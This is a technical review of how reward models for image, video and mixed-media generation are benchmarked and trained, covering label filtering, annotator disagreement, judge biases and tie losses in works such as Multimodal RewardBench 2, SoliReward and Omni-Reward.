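A benchmark for reward models needs correct labels, and one way to get them is to leave out the pairs that people disagree about. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) did this for four tasks: generating images from prompts, editing images, writing answers that mix text and pictures (an illustrated how-to guide, for example), and solving visual puzzles. Each task has 1,000 preference pairs. The outputs come from 23 systems, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

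### From candidate pair to benchmark

The first three tasks share one procedure. Nine model judges, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, first compare each pair of responses, such as two images that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made from the same prompt. Each judges the pair twice, once in each order, because model judges tend to favour one position. If at least 90% of the 18 verdicts (17 or 18) favour the same response, Multimodal RewardBench 2 drops the pair as too easy. This rule removes only very lopsided pairs. If two of the nine judges always picked the first response, their verdicts would split evenly, and no pair could reach 17.

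The remaining pairs go to three professional annotators from the company Surge AI, who earn $85 an hour and don't know which model made which image. They rate each image on four-point scales for qualities such as how well it matches the prompt, then give an overall preference and explain it. Hu and colleagues describe the preference scale as having seven points but list only six options, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. Both middle options begin with "unsure".

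Multimodal RewardBench 2 then drops a pair if the highest and lowest ratings are more than four points apart, if the average falls between 3.0 and 4.0, or if the majority vote is a tie. In the example pair, which was kept, annotators preferred the second image because the first showed five people, which didn't match the prompt.

Annotators rated about 5,900 pairs, 3,000 of which ended up in the benchmark. Excluding ties, agreement on these 3,000 was 95.3% for images, 96.3% for editing and 95.2% for mixed answers.

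### Why 95% is not the reliability of human judgement

These filters remove nearly every pair on which annotators clearly disagreed. If the six options are numbered from 1 to 6, 5 and 6 favour A, 1 and 2 favour B, and 3 and 4 count as ties. Ratings of 6, 6 and 1 fail because the highest and lowest are five points apart, and ratings of 5, 5 and 2 fail because they average 4.0. A two-to-one split survives only if the dissenter has a marginal preference and at least one of the other two has a strong one, as in 6, 5 and 2.

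As with *HelpSteer3-Preference*, even random ratings would show high agreement after this filtering. If three people chose at random among the six options, with equal probability, the filters would keep 38% of their pairs. On those pairs, two people who both stated a preference would agree 76% of the time, and a person who stated a preference would match the majority 91% of the time. The paper doesn't specify which kind of agreement its 95% figure measures. If it is agreement with the majority, it is only slightly higher than the 91% that random ratings would produce.

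The annotation company also flagged disagreements for review, and reviewers corrected some of the judgements, so the three ratings were not fully independent.

We can't calculate the original agreement rate, because the paper doesn't give the number of pairs that each filter removed. The team may also have left out some good pairs to reach a round 1,000 per task. If annotators agreed on half of the discarded pairs, the overall rate would be about 73%, the same as *Align Anything* reports for text. That rate would still be for unusually hard pairs, because the model judges had already removed the easiest ones. The similar figures for the three tasks also don't show that images and mixed answers are equally easy to judge, because the pairs for all three went through the same filters.

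Whether a pair is kept also depends on who judges it. Among the experts who compared Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, one never declared a tie and another declared ties in 25.7% of comparisons. The experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group's ranking.

### What filtering gains and what it hides

Wrong labels compress the scores on a benchmark. Suppose a judge picks the truly better output with probability $a$, a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The measured accuracy is then

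$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

Agreement on images from similar generators implies 23% label noise. At that rate, a perfect judge would score 77%, and a real difference of 10 points between two judges would shrink to 5.4. With 2% noise, the perfect judge would score 98% and the difference would be 9.6 points.

In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three experts relabel the roughly 1,700 image comparisons in GenAI-Bench, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. (This GenAI-Bench is not the set of ratings from the earlier comparison of images and video.) The accuracy of GPT-5.4 rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, and that of the reward model HPSv3 from 70.9% to 81.0%. The rise comes partly from removing wrong labels and partly from removing hard pairs, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

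The hard pairs matter because training a generator means comparing outputs of similar quality. A benchmark without such pairs doesn't penalize a judge that confidently picks a winner between two equally good images. *EditScore* kept the difficult cases by having paired annotators discuss each set of edited images until they agreed on a joint ranking, with ties allowed. Because each pair ranked the images together, there is no independent second opinion.

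Filtering pairs with model judges hides mistakes that the judges share. In a check on about 400 pairs, the annotators' label contradicted the judges' near-unanimous verdict on about 10% of the pairs that the filter removed. Some of those labels may be wrong, but in the other cases almost every model judge makes the same mistake. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the pairs that would be most useful for testing model judges.

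Both filters also exaggerate the advantage of people over models. Hu and colleagues compare accuracy of over 90% for people with 66% to 75% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they had first removed pairs on which the models agreed, and then pairs on which the people disagreed. In the check on 400 pairs, the nine judges' joint verdict matched the annotators on 88% of the removed pairs and 74% of the pairs that were kept.

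### Scores since the benchmark appeared

Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge in the original tests, scoring 74.4% on images, 74.9% on editing, 76.4% on mixed answers and 79.5% on reasoning. GPT-4o, which many earlier benchmarks used as their judge, scored between 52% and 65%.

Much of the work since then has models write criteria before they judge. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model explains why people preferred the winner in each labelled pair. A second step checks that the explanation leads to the right label, and the explanations that pass become one checklist. RubricRM instead writes new criteria for each prompt, weights them and scores both images on each. *Think Before You Score* (2026) introduces TRM, which also writes criteria for each case but scores one image at a time.

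| Judge | Reported by | Images (%) | Editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Hu and colleagues | 70.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hu and colleagues | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a checklist | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kan and colleagues | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kan and colleagues | 70.8 | 71.7 |
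| Qwen3.5-397B | Kan and colleagues | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| RubricRM (9B) | Kan and colleagues | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| TRM (9B) | *Think Before You Score* | 67.9 | 58.2 |

With 1,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so many of these differences are small relative to that error. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-5, perhaps because the two teams gave their judges different instructions. A checklist raised GPT-5's score on images from 70.5% to 74.7%.

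Random error explains few of the judges' mistakes. When Hu and colleagues asked each judge the same question nine times and took the majority verdict, the GPT and Gemini models gained about one point and the Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. If the mistakes had been mostly random, voting would have removed many of them.

The choice of pairs affects model judges much as it affects people. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of image pairs when the images came from different generators, but on 70.4% when they came from the same one.

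### The decline of older image reward models

Reward models trained on people's choices between images from earlier generators did far worse. ImageReward scored 54.0%, HPS v2 54.7%, PickScore 58.6% and HPSv3 60.2%. They score between 65% and 83% on choices from their own datasets.

Hu and colleagues suggest that these models learned from the output of older generators and don't cope well with newer images. But the benchmark's pairs could also just be harder, since the team removed the easy ones. The tests by Kan and colleagues help to tell these explanations apart:

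| Judge | GenAI-Bench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench 2, images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| PickScore | 70.0 | 57.6 |
| HPSv3 | 70.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8 | 70.8 |

The general models improved on the newer benchmark, so the reward models' decline has a more specific cause than greater overall difficulty. The cause could be the newer generators or the changed prompts, more of which require reasoning or legible lettering. The annotators may also have applied different standards, because they rated the match to the prompt before choosing a winner.

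Training on preferences still helps. A measure based on CLIP, the model PickScore builds on, scored 51.0% without such training, and UnifiedReward scored 9.4 points higher than the model it builds on. Even so, a reward model trained in 2023 is now close to useless for comparing two images from recent generators.

### Answers with an image attached

In the reasoning task, three annotators checked each answer on its own rather than comparing two answers. The preferred answer in a pair is correct, and none of the three found a major error in its reasoning. The rejected answer is either wrong, or correct with reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed. Some answers are plain text, while others include pictures that the system made as it worked, such as an enlarged detail of the puzzle.

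When one answer has a picture and the other doesn't, model judges lean heavily towards the picture. The table combines both types of rejected answer, weighted by the number of pairs:

| Judge | Accuracy, both answers text only (%) | Accuracy, better answer has an image (%) | Accuracy, better answer is text only (%) | Gap between the last two (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 85 | 12 | 73 |
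| GPT-5 | 79 | 88 | 39 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57 | 77 | 41 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 81 | 53 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 86 | 70 | 16 |

Hu and colleagues highlight the gaps of 27.7 to 49.3 points for the three judges in the middle of the table. For Gemini 3 Pro, they report a gap of 17.9 points, based only on pairs where the rejected answer was correct but badly reasoned.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a sense of the size of this bias. Suppose GPT-5 adds $q$ to an answer's score for being the better one and $b$ for containing an image. Its accuracy was 88.2% when the better answer had the image and 38.9% when it didn't, so

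$$q + b = \ln\frac{0.882}{0.118} = 2.01, \qquad q - b = \ln\frac{0.389}{0.611} = -0.45$$

This gives $q = 0.78$ and $b = 1.23$, so having an image counted about 1.6 times as much in GPT-5's judgements as being the better answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives 1.35 for the better answer and 0.49 for the image. The estimates assume that both kinds of mixed pair are equally difficult.

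Part of the bias may come from the judges' instructions, which asked them to consider depth and level of detail as well as accuracy, while the labels depend only on whether the answer and its reasoning are correct. A picture can add detail to a wrong answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links errors by such judges to putting too much weight on how informative an answer is. If an illustrated answer looks more informative, the preference for images would resemble the preference for long answers in text. People might have the same bias, but this design can't detect it because annotators saw one answer at a time.

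A judge that is fairly accurate within one medium can therefore be unreliable when comparing answers across media. GPT-5 chose correctly in 79% of pairs with two text answers, and the 39% could not be predicted from that figure. A generator that can choose whether to include a picture would learn from such a judge to add one to almost every answer, including wrong ones. Testing a reward model separately on text pairs and image pairs would not reveal this problem.

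### Choosing the best of several outputs

Hu and colleagues also tested whether judges that score higher on Multimodal RewardBench 2 are better at picking outputs on other benchmarks. For each prompt, a generator produced eight outputs, and a judge picked one through a knockout tournament. They tested seven judges on four other benchmarks, with a stronger and a weaker generator for each. When GPT-5 was the judge, the score of the image generator FLUX rose from 73% to 79%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual reasoning problems rose from 32% to 45%. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the quality of the outputs it picked was above 0.8 in every case.

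With only seven judges, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.97. The eight results involve the same judges, so they support one another less than they seem to. Stronger general models also tend to be better at most things, so the correlation may not hold for reward models of similar strength.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found no such relationship among their own reward models, as higher benchmark accuracy did not predict better choices when the models picked the best of 16 outputs. Each reward model combines a general model that stays fixed with a small added layer that turns the general model's internal signals into a score. The team trained this layer without human preferences, teaching it to score a real caption above a copy with one detail changed, such as a blue fence in place of a red one.

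The team then trained the layer on a generator's own outputs, which an automatic check had labelled as successes or failures. This version was 61.5% accurate on a benchmark of answers about images, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier versions. But it was the only one of the three to choose captions that mentioned absent objects less often than the generator's default captions did, by 5.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with images, choosing from 12 per prompt. Of two versions trained on the generator's own output, the one that chose better images scored lower on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

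The two sets of results are compatible. A benchmark can separate GPT-5 from a small open model without showing which of two similar reward models will work better with a particular generator, because the generator's mistakes may differ from those in the benchmark.

A reward model can be useful even if its accuracy is low. In *Think Before You Score*, TRM scored 58.2% on the benchmark's editing pairs and a much larger version of EditScore scored 53.3%. These figures probably count ties as errors, since an untrained model scored 30.9%, well below chance. Training an image editor with either reward model raised the editor's score on a separate benchmark from 4.30 to about 4.5. Training combines many judgements, so random mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent preference, such as one for attached images, would accumulate.

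## Learning from video labels that annotators dispute (SoliReward and calibrated rewards)

A benchmark can leave out disputed pairs, but a reward model used in training has to handle them. To get better labels for video, one team changed the question it asked annotators, another replaced disputed ratings with a model's predictions, and a third asked people to judge only the close pairs. The first two approaches treat disagreement mostly as error, though some of it probably isn't.

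### Pass or fail instead of better or worse

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, blame the usual question, which asks annotators to pick the better of two videos. If the videos are about equally good, the annotator's choice is arbitrary, but it enters the training data as a preference. A tie option only partly helps, because annotators differ in how close two videos must be before they call a tie. Rating scales have the same problem, because annotators differ on where the boundary between a 3 and a 4 lies. Lian and colleagues attribute the very low agreement in VideoFeedback to this.

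SoliReward's annotators watch one video at a time and pass or fail it on subject deformity (such as melting faces or impossible limbs), physical plausibility and match to the prompt. They labelled 250,000 videos for training and another 50,000 for testing. The test videos came from generators such as Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0.

Five annotators also labeled a sample in both formats. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for pass/fail labels and 0.35 for comparisons. Raw agreement was 77% and 55%, but these percentages aren't comparable because chance agreement differed. It was 55% for pass/fail labels, which have two possible answers. For comparisons, the published kappa implies chance agreement of 30%, which requires at least four possible answers.

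The sample was also small. When no labels are missing, alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by $(1-\kappa)/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, so the published values imply roughly 75 videos and 60 pairs. By a rough estimate, the gap between 0.49 and 0.35 is a little under two standard errors, which makes the advantage of pass/fail labels plausible but uncertain.

### Pairs and ties from single labels

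Lian and colleagues turn pass/fail labels into preference pairs to get a graded score. Any video that passed beats any video that failed, even if the prompts were different, so a good clip of a dancer can beat a bad clip of a waterfall. A thousand passes and a thousand failures would yield a million pairs, but these contain only 2,000 judgements, and one wrong label could affect a thousand pairs. Training on pairs that shared a prompt gave almost the same accuracy as mixing prompts. The main benefit of mixing is that a prompt with only one video is still usable.

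The team sampled 350,000 of these pairs and added 150,000 ties, each between two videos that passed. The loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)$$

The loss for a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 when they are 1 point apart and 1.55 when they are 3 points apart. Without ties, training pushes the scores of passing videos above those of failing ones but doesn't limit how much the passing videos' scores can differ. A reward model could then give a few passing videos very high scores for some irrelevant feature, such as a blurred background, and a generator trained with it would learn to add that feature to everything.

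The formula also suggests that forced choices do less harm than Lian and colleagues argue. If annotators pick at random between two equally good videos, each video is preferred in half the labels on average, and the average Bradley–Terry loss equals the tie loss above. Arbitrary answers therefore add noise to the scores without biasing them. The noise still matters when each pair has only one label.

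Treating two passing videos as a tie makes sense only if they are about equally good on the criterion being judged. Lian and colleagues suggest asking whether two videos that pass could still differ noticeably. Ties work for correctly drawn hands, because one is as correct as another. But two videos can both be attractive enough to pass while one is clearly more beautiful, and calling them a tie would teach the reward model to ignore the difference. Lian and colleagues never pair two failures as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

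*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* keeps every kind of tie when training its reward model, VideoReward. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, use the same loss, a version of the Rao–Kupper formula, with a setting that makes a tie 67% likely when the model scores two videos equally. However, they derive the ties from ratings. Five annotators rate each video from 1 to 3 on motion, match to the prompt and visual quality. The researchers double the first two ratings, add up the points, and call two videos tied if their totals differ by at most 1.

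Under this rule, a video that is one point better on motion and one point worse on prompt match ties with the other video. Some of these ties are therefore trade-offs that viewers might care a lot about. Kappa was 0.68 on a sample of 1,000 pairs, after annotators had repeatedly rated pilot batches and discussed their disagreements until agreement stabilised. This training reduces mistakes, but it may also replace annotators' own standards with a shared one.

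### Effects on accuracy and on generated videos

In tests of deformity and physical plausibility, SoliReward scored the passing video higher in 80.1% of pairs from unfamiliar generators, compared with 71.6% for VideoReward. Some of that lead must come from SoliReward's training on the same pass/fail question. In tests of how well videos matched the prompt, SoliReward was 79.0% accurate on videos like those in its training data but 60.3% accurate on videos from unfamiliar generators, about the same as an older model, VideoPhy (60.5%).

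Lian and colleagues then used several reward models to train the generator HunyuanVideo. Human fidelity in the table is an automatic measure from VBench-2.0 that covers anatomy, clothing and whether a person keeps the same identity.

| Reward used in training | Reward accuracy (%) | Human fidelity | VideoReward's motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward's motion score | – | 0.870 | 0.16 |
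| SoliReward without ties | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward with ties among passes and among failures | 77.8 | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| SoliReward with ties among passes only | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.33 |

Including ties among passes hardly changed the reward model's accuracy but improved the generator on both measures. Most of the gain in human fidelity came from identity, which rose from 0.79 to 0.86, while anatomy stayed at 0.92. Ties also helped with a different reward model architecture, raising fidelity from 0.867 to 0.886. However, all of these measures are automatic. Oddly, training on SoliReward also raised VideoReward's motion score more than training on that score directly, so some runs may simply have gone better than others.

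Lian and colleagues attribute the benefit to ties keeping the scores of good videos close together. This can't be the whole explanation, because their training method generates eight videos per prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Halving every score would therefore leave the results, called advantages, unchanged. Ties can help only by changing the scores relative to one another, for example by bringing an outlier that would otherwise dominate its group closer to the rest. The team did find that the top-ranked videos in each group had smaller advantages when the reward model had trained on ties.

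In another experiment, Lian and colleagues added a loss that trains the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail. Accuracy barely changed (78.3% against 78.5%), but human fidelity after training the generator fell from 0.900 to 0.883. They attribute this drop to a smaller gap between the scores of passing and failing videos. The same doubt applies here, since a uniformly smaller gap would have had no effect. The classification loss probably distorted the scores in some other way.

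### Replacing disputed ratings with a model's scores

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, keep ordinary ratings but change the ones that annotators dispute. They use Video-Bench, a dataset in which four people rated each video, and train on the ratings for two qualities, motion and whether the action matches the prompt. They count a video as agreed if at least three of its four ratings are identical and the fourth is within one point of them.

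A video rated 4, 4, 4 and 3 counts as agreed, because only one rating differs from the most common one, and by only one point. A video rated 4, 4, 3 and 3 counts as disputed, because two ratings differ from the most common one, whether that is taken to be 4 or 3. The disputed set therefore includes videos whose ratings differ by only one point, along with videos rated 5, 5, 1 and 1. If a video falls exactly between a 3 and a 4, and each annotator is equally likely to give either, the four annotators will split two against two 37.5% of the time.

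The rule is still fairly strict, because random ratings would pass 6% of the time on a five-point scale and 23% on a three-point one. In Video-Bench, 71% of videos passed on action and 57% on motion, leaving 471 disputed videos for action and 703 for motion.

Zhai and colleagues train a scorer on the agreed videos, then use its predictions in place of people's ratings on the disputed ones. They call the result calibrated labels. This is how reward models trained on different labels performed:

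| Training labels | Action, with ties (%) | Action, without ties (%) | Motion, with ties (%) | Motion, without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings, as many as in the agreed set | 54.7 | 74.2 | 67.7 | 80.3 |
| Agreed videos only | 59.6 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 84.9 |
| All raw ratings | 58.6 | 80.3 | 65.7 | 86.4 |
| Agreed and rescored videos (calibrated) | 60.6 | 83.3 | 71.7 | 87.9 |

These percentages fit a test of 99 pairs, 66 of which weren't ties. Leaving ties aside, calibration raised the number of correct answers from 53 to 55 on action and from 57 to 58 on motion. The largest gain over training on all the raw ratings was six pairs out of 99, so chance could explain the differences. Training on all the raw ratings did about as well as training on the agreed videos alone, which fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that low-confidence labels are better than no labels.

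The results for generated videos are more consistent. Zhai and colleagues trained three generators, and tried two other training methods on one of them. In all five cases, the calibrated reward model led to a higher average on automatic measures than the raw one did, by 1.0 to 2.1 points. But if every comparison used the same two reward models, one lucky reward-model training run could have produced all five gains. Two of the generators also became worse at keeping their subjects consistent.

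### A distribution with a single target

The reward model by Zhai and colleagues predicts a distribution of scores for each video, which is meant to reflect the variety of human preferences. They train it partly by minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. But the target is a single calibrated score, $y$. If the predicted distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared version of the distance for one quality is

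$$W_2^2 = (\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

This is lowest when $\mu=y$ and $\sigma=0$, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty, even on a video that people rated 5, 5, 1 and 1. Adding this loss raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.4 points in another small test, but the model can't have learned about disagreement this way, because the targets contain no information about it.

Zhai and colleagues also compared two ways of training on noisy ratings. Pointwise training teaches the model to predict each video's rating, while pairwise training teaches it which of two videos people rated higher. As noise increased, accuracy fell substantially with pairwise training but held up better with pointwise training.

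For example, suppose two videos deserve ratings of 3.4 and 3.6, and each average rating has a typical error of half a point. The ratings will put the videos in the wrong order 39% of the time. In pairwise training, each wrong ordering becomes a reversed preference, even though each rating is only about half a point off.

This result concerns pairs derived from ratings, so it doesn't show that asking people to compare videos is worse than asking them to rate. SoliReward also derives its pairs from single labels, but each pair has one video that passed and one that failed. This avoids many of these reversals, though not the ones involving videos near the pass mark.

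### Saving people for the close pairs

Another option is to leave the easy comparisons to a model judge, as Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did in *VA-Judger* for videos with sound. Their easy pairs match a strong generator against a weak one, and their hard pairs are two samples from the same generator. In pilot tests with 200 pairs of each kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with annotators on 80% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones. The team therefore let Gemini label 4,390 easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard pairs, which saved about a third of the human work. (Artificially damaged videos are even cheaper, since nobody has to label them.)

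For each hard pair, annotators chose the better clip and marked which of five qualities supported the choice, such as audio quality or match to the prompt. Gemini then wrote a scored explanation. The team kept the explanation only if it favoured the same clip as the annotator and gave that clip a higher score on every quality the annotator had marked. This left 4,436 explanations for the reward model to imitate. A final round of reinforcement learning used nearly all the hard pairs, including pairs that Gemini had got wrong.

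The 60% figure is best compared with how often people agree with each other, which was 57% to 62% of the time for Tam and colleagues' annotators on pairs without defects. If Huang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 60% of the time, even an ideal judge would match one of them only 60% to 72% of the time. Gemini may therefore have predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another person would. Human labels would still be useful then, because they record what people prefer rather than what Gemini prefers, but they wouldn't be much more consistent.

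The finished reward model was right on 66.0% of 250 new hard pairs and 63.4% of 500 pairs from unfamiliar generators. The model it builds on scored about 55% on both. The main results don't include a version trained on Gemini's labels for the hard pairs, which would show how much the human labels contributed.

Unlike the other two teams, Huang and colleagues asked people to judge the generated videos. Twenty adults compared three versions of the generator LTX-2 on 200 prompts. They chose the version trained with VA-Judger 62% of the time, the version trained on a mix of automatic measures 28%, and the original 10%.

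### Differences of taste that rescoring may erase

Zhai and colleagues say disputed ratings are unsuitable for training because they don't reflect genuine preferences. They don't test this, which they could do by asking the same annotators twice. If two people like slow, dreamlike movement and two find it lifeless, all four ratings may be sincere. A scorer trained only on videos that people agree about has no examples of such a split, yet it gives one score in place of all four opinions. This would affect up to 29% of the videos for action and 43% for motion.

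The objection is weaker for questions with a factual answer, such as whether a person in a video waves as the prompt requested. A good scorer might correct annotators who missed the wave, but people should still check the corrections. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) looks for suspect labels by measuring how strongly training on each example affects the model's fit to that same example. Some flagged videos had received the lowest score for prompt match but, on a second look, did match the prompt. The paper attributes the conflict to rigid annotation rules. A flagged label may therefore correctly apply a strict rule, and people still have to judge whether the rule is right.

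Other methods keep the disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that annotators often form clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around an average. The distributions its model predicted had several peaks more often when people disagreed more. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's text ratings to predict how many annotators would give each rating. Given a strongly disputed pair and another pair, it identified the disputed one 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for their mean-and-variance model. Both models learned from individual ratings, which calibration discards for disputed videos.

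Simple choices between two outputs don't contain enough information to learn the variance. If each output's reward follows a normal distribution and the two are independent, the probability that someone prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two coarse anchors, which supply extra information about the scale, are enough to determine both the means and the variances.

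A distribution still doesn't show who holds which opinion. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes learning a few reward functions that all annotators share, and separate weights for each annotator. Suppose one function measures calm movement and another measures energy. Video A scores 2 and 0 on them, and video B scores 0 and 2. An annotator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 1.6 points and B 0.4, and so prefers A. An annotator with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives A 0.6 and B 1.4, and so prefers B, without either label being an error.

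For *TasteRoute*, Tam and colleagues collected separate labels for shared standards and personal taste. Annotators first marked each video as reject, borderline or accept on four criteria: legible text, consistent motion, realistic subjects and following the instructions. Then they ranked the videos by personal preference. Before starting, they met to agree on what counted as a defect, but the team deliberately didn't try to make their preferences agree.

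TasteRoute uses these labels to choose a generator for each request before any video exists, so it isn't a reward model for finished videos. But a reward model could use the same division, with one shared score for defects and separate scores for preferences among acceptable videos. SoliReward's pass/fail labels would suit the defect score, but they can't supply the preference scores because they don't rank the videos that pass.

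Tam and colleagues' results show why a single ranking is not enough. For a given request, an annotator's favourite generator matched the other annotators' favourite only 34% to 55% of the time, compared with 19% to 28% for a random pick. In 7% of cases the majority's preferences were circular (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A), so no single set of scores could reproduce them.

Individual tastes are hard for a model to learn. A model trained on one person's rankings needed about ten groups of up to six videos to outperform a model trained on the same number of groups from everyone. Information about the user helped most when at least two annotators shared a favourite, raising the share of correct picks from 36.7% to 50.1%. When every annotator had a different favourite, the share rose only from 25.9% to 28.7%, which could be due to chance. Nine annotators are too few to show whether people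 fall into a few groups that could each share a reward model.

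## One reward model for text, images and video (Omni-Reward)

Developers of a model that produces text, images and video could train it with a separate reward model for each medium or with a single mixed-modality reward model, which learns from judgements of all three. If people judge some media less reliably than others, the single model learns from labels of unequal quality.

### What unequal label noise would do

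The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It applies the accuracy formula given earlier to the agreement rates that Ji and colleagues measured without written critiques.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators (%) | 73.2 | 63.2 | 60.8 |
| Implied accuracy of one label (%) | 84 | 76 | 73 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of three (%) | 93 | 85 | 82 |
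| Bradley–Terry score difference for a typical pair | 1.66 | 1.14 | 1.01 |

The last row is $\ln(q/(1-q))$, the score difference that best fits labels with accuracy $q$.

A perfect reward model would match 84% of single labels on text but only 73% on video, so the same score can reflect different accuracy in different media. If a reward model matched 70% of single labels in all three media, its real accuracy after correcting for wrong labels would be 79% on text, 89% on images and 93% on video. It would therefore have the most room for improvement on text.

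Score differences aren't comparable either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes noise of this kind with a temperature $T$ that divides every score difference:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{T}\right)$$

If annotators label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%. If typical pairs differed equally in real quality in all three media, annotators would judge images at 1.46 times the temperature of text, and video at 1.65 times. A difference of one point would then represent a larger gap in quality between two videos than between two texts.

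Single scores are even harder to compare. As Li and colleagues point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Bradley–Terry training allows the scores for each prompt to shift by a different constant, so a video that scores 2 isn't necessarily better than a text that scores 1. This matters most for a system that has to choose between media, such as whether to answer with a paragraph or a clip.

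Noise also reduces how much the reward model learns from each label. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, every label pushes the two scores apart by the same amount. Of 100 text labels, 84 push the right way and 16 the wrong way, so their net effect equals that of 68 correct labels. The equivalent is about 51 for images and 46 for video. Extra annotators can make up for this, but matching the 93% accuracy that three annotators reach on text takes seven on images and nine on video.

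The generator then receives a weaker signal too. If a generator initially produces the better and the worse output equally often, and is trained with the drift penalty described earlier at $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal generator would produce the better output 97% of the time for text, 91% for images and 88% for video. Some training methods, including the one used in the SoliReward experiments, divide the scores in each group of outputs by their standard deviation. This would cancel a uniform difference in scale, but it would also discard the information that the video labels were less certain.

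These estimates assume that every pair has a correct label, that all pairs in a medium are equally difficult, and that annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate. The earlier doubts about what the figures measure and how the pairs were chosen also apply. The gap between images and video is within sampling error. With written critiques, the implied accuracies are closer together, at 85%, 81% and 78%.

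Learning is still possible with as much label noise as is implied for video. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless judge would have given. The results followed the same trend as without noise, though the paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons. A developer would therefore want extra data for video, the noisiest medium, but video often has the least data.

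### Omni-Reward

Omni-Reward, by Jin and colleagues, consists of a benchmark, a training dataset and two reward models. The training data are mostly existing datasets:

| What the pairs compare | Pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 74,277 | 23 |
| Written answers about images | 161,302 | 51 |
| Images | 70,008 | 22 |
| Videos | 11,795 | 4 |

About 69,000 of these pairs, none of them video, come with a written criterion. GPT-4o wrote each criterion and labelled which output better met it, and three other models checked the label.

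The main reward model builds on MiniCPM-o-2.6, a general model that takes text, images, video and audio as input. The reward model gives each output a score. Jin and colleagues trained it with the standard Bradley–Terry loss and treated every medium the same way.

The benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, has 3,725 items across nine tasks, each with a written criterion for choosing between two outputs. For a portrait of an owl-like character, for example, one criterion is a symmetrical face. Three of the paper's authors annotated the items. They dropped 15% because they couldn't agree on them and another 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific. Their alpha pools all nine tasks, so it can't be used to check the ordering in the illustration.

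Jin and colleagues trained the same model on different parts of the data to test how training on one medium affects results on the others. The first figure in each cell includes ties, and the figure in brackets excludes them.

| Training data | Text (%) | Images (%) | Video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model prompted as a judge) | 61.4 (74.0) | 47.3 (58.5) | 39.7 (61.2) |
| Texts | 74.3 (85.2) | 45.4 (51.5) | 43.9 (49.8) |
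| Written answers about images | 74.5 (85.8) | 41.5 (47.6) | 48.8 (54.9) |
| Images and videos | 52.3 (59.8) | 58.9 (67.8) | 64.8 (73.6) |
| Everything | 75.3 (85.8) | 58.3 (67.1) | 64.1 (72.8) |

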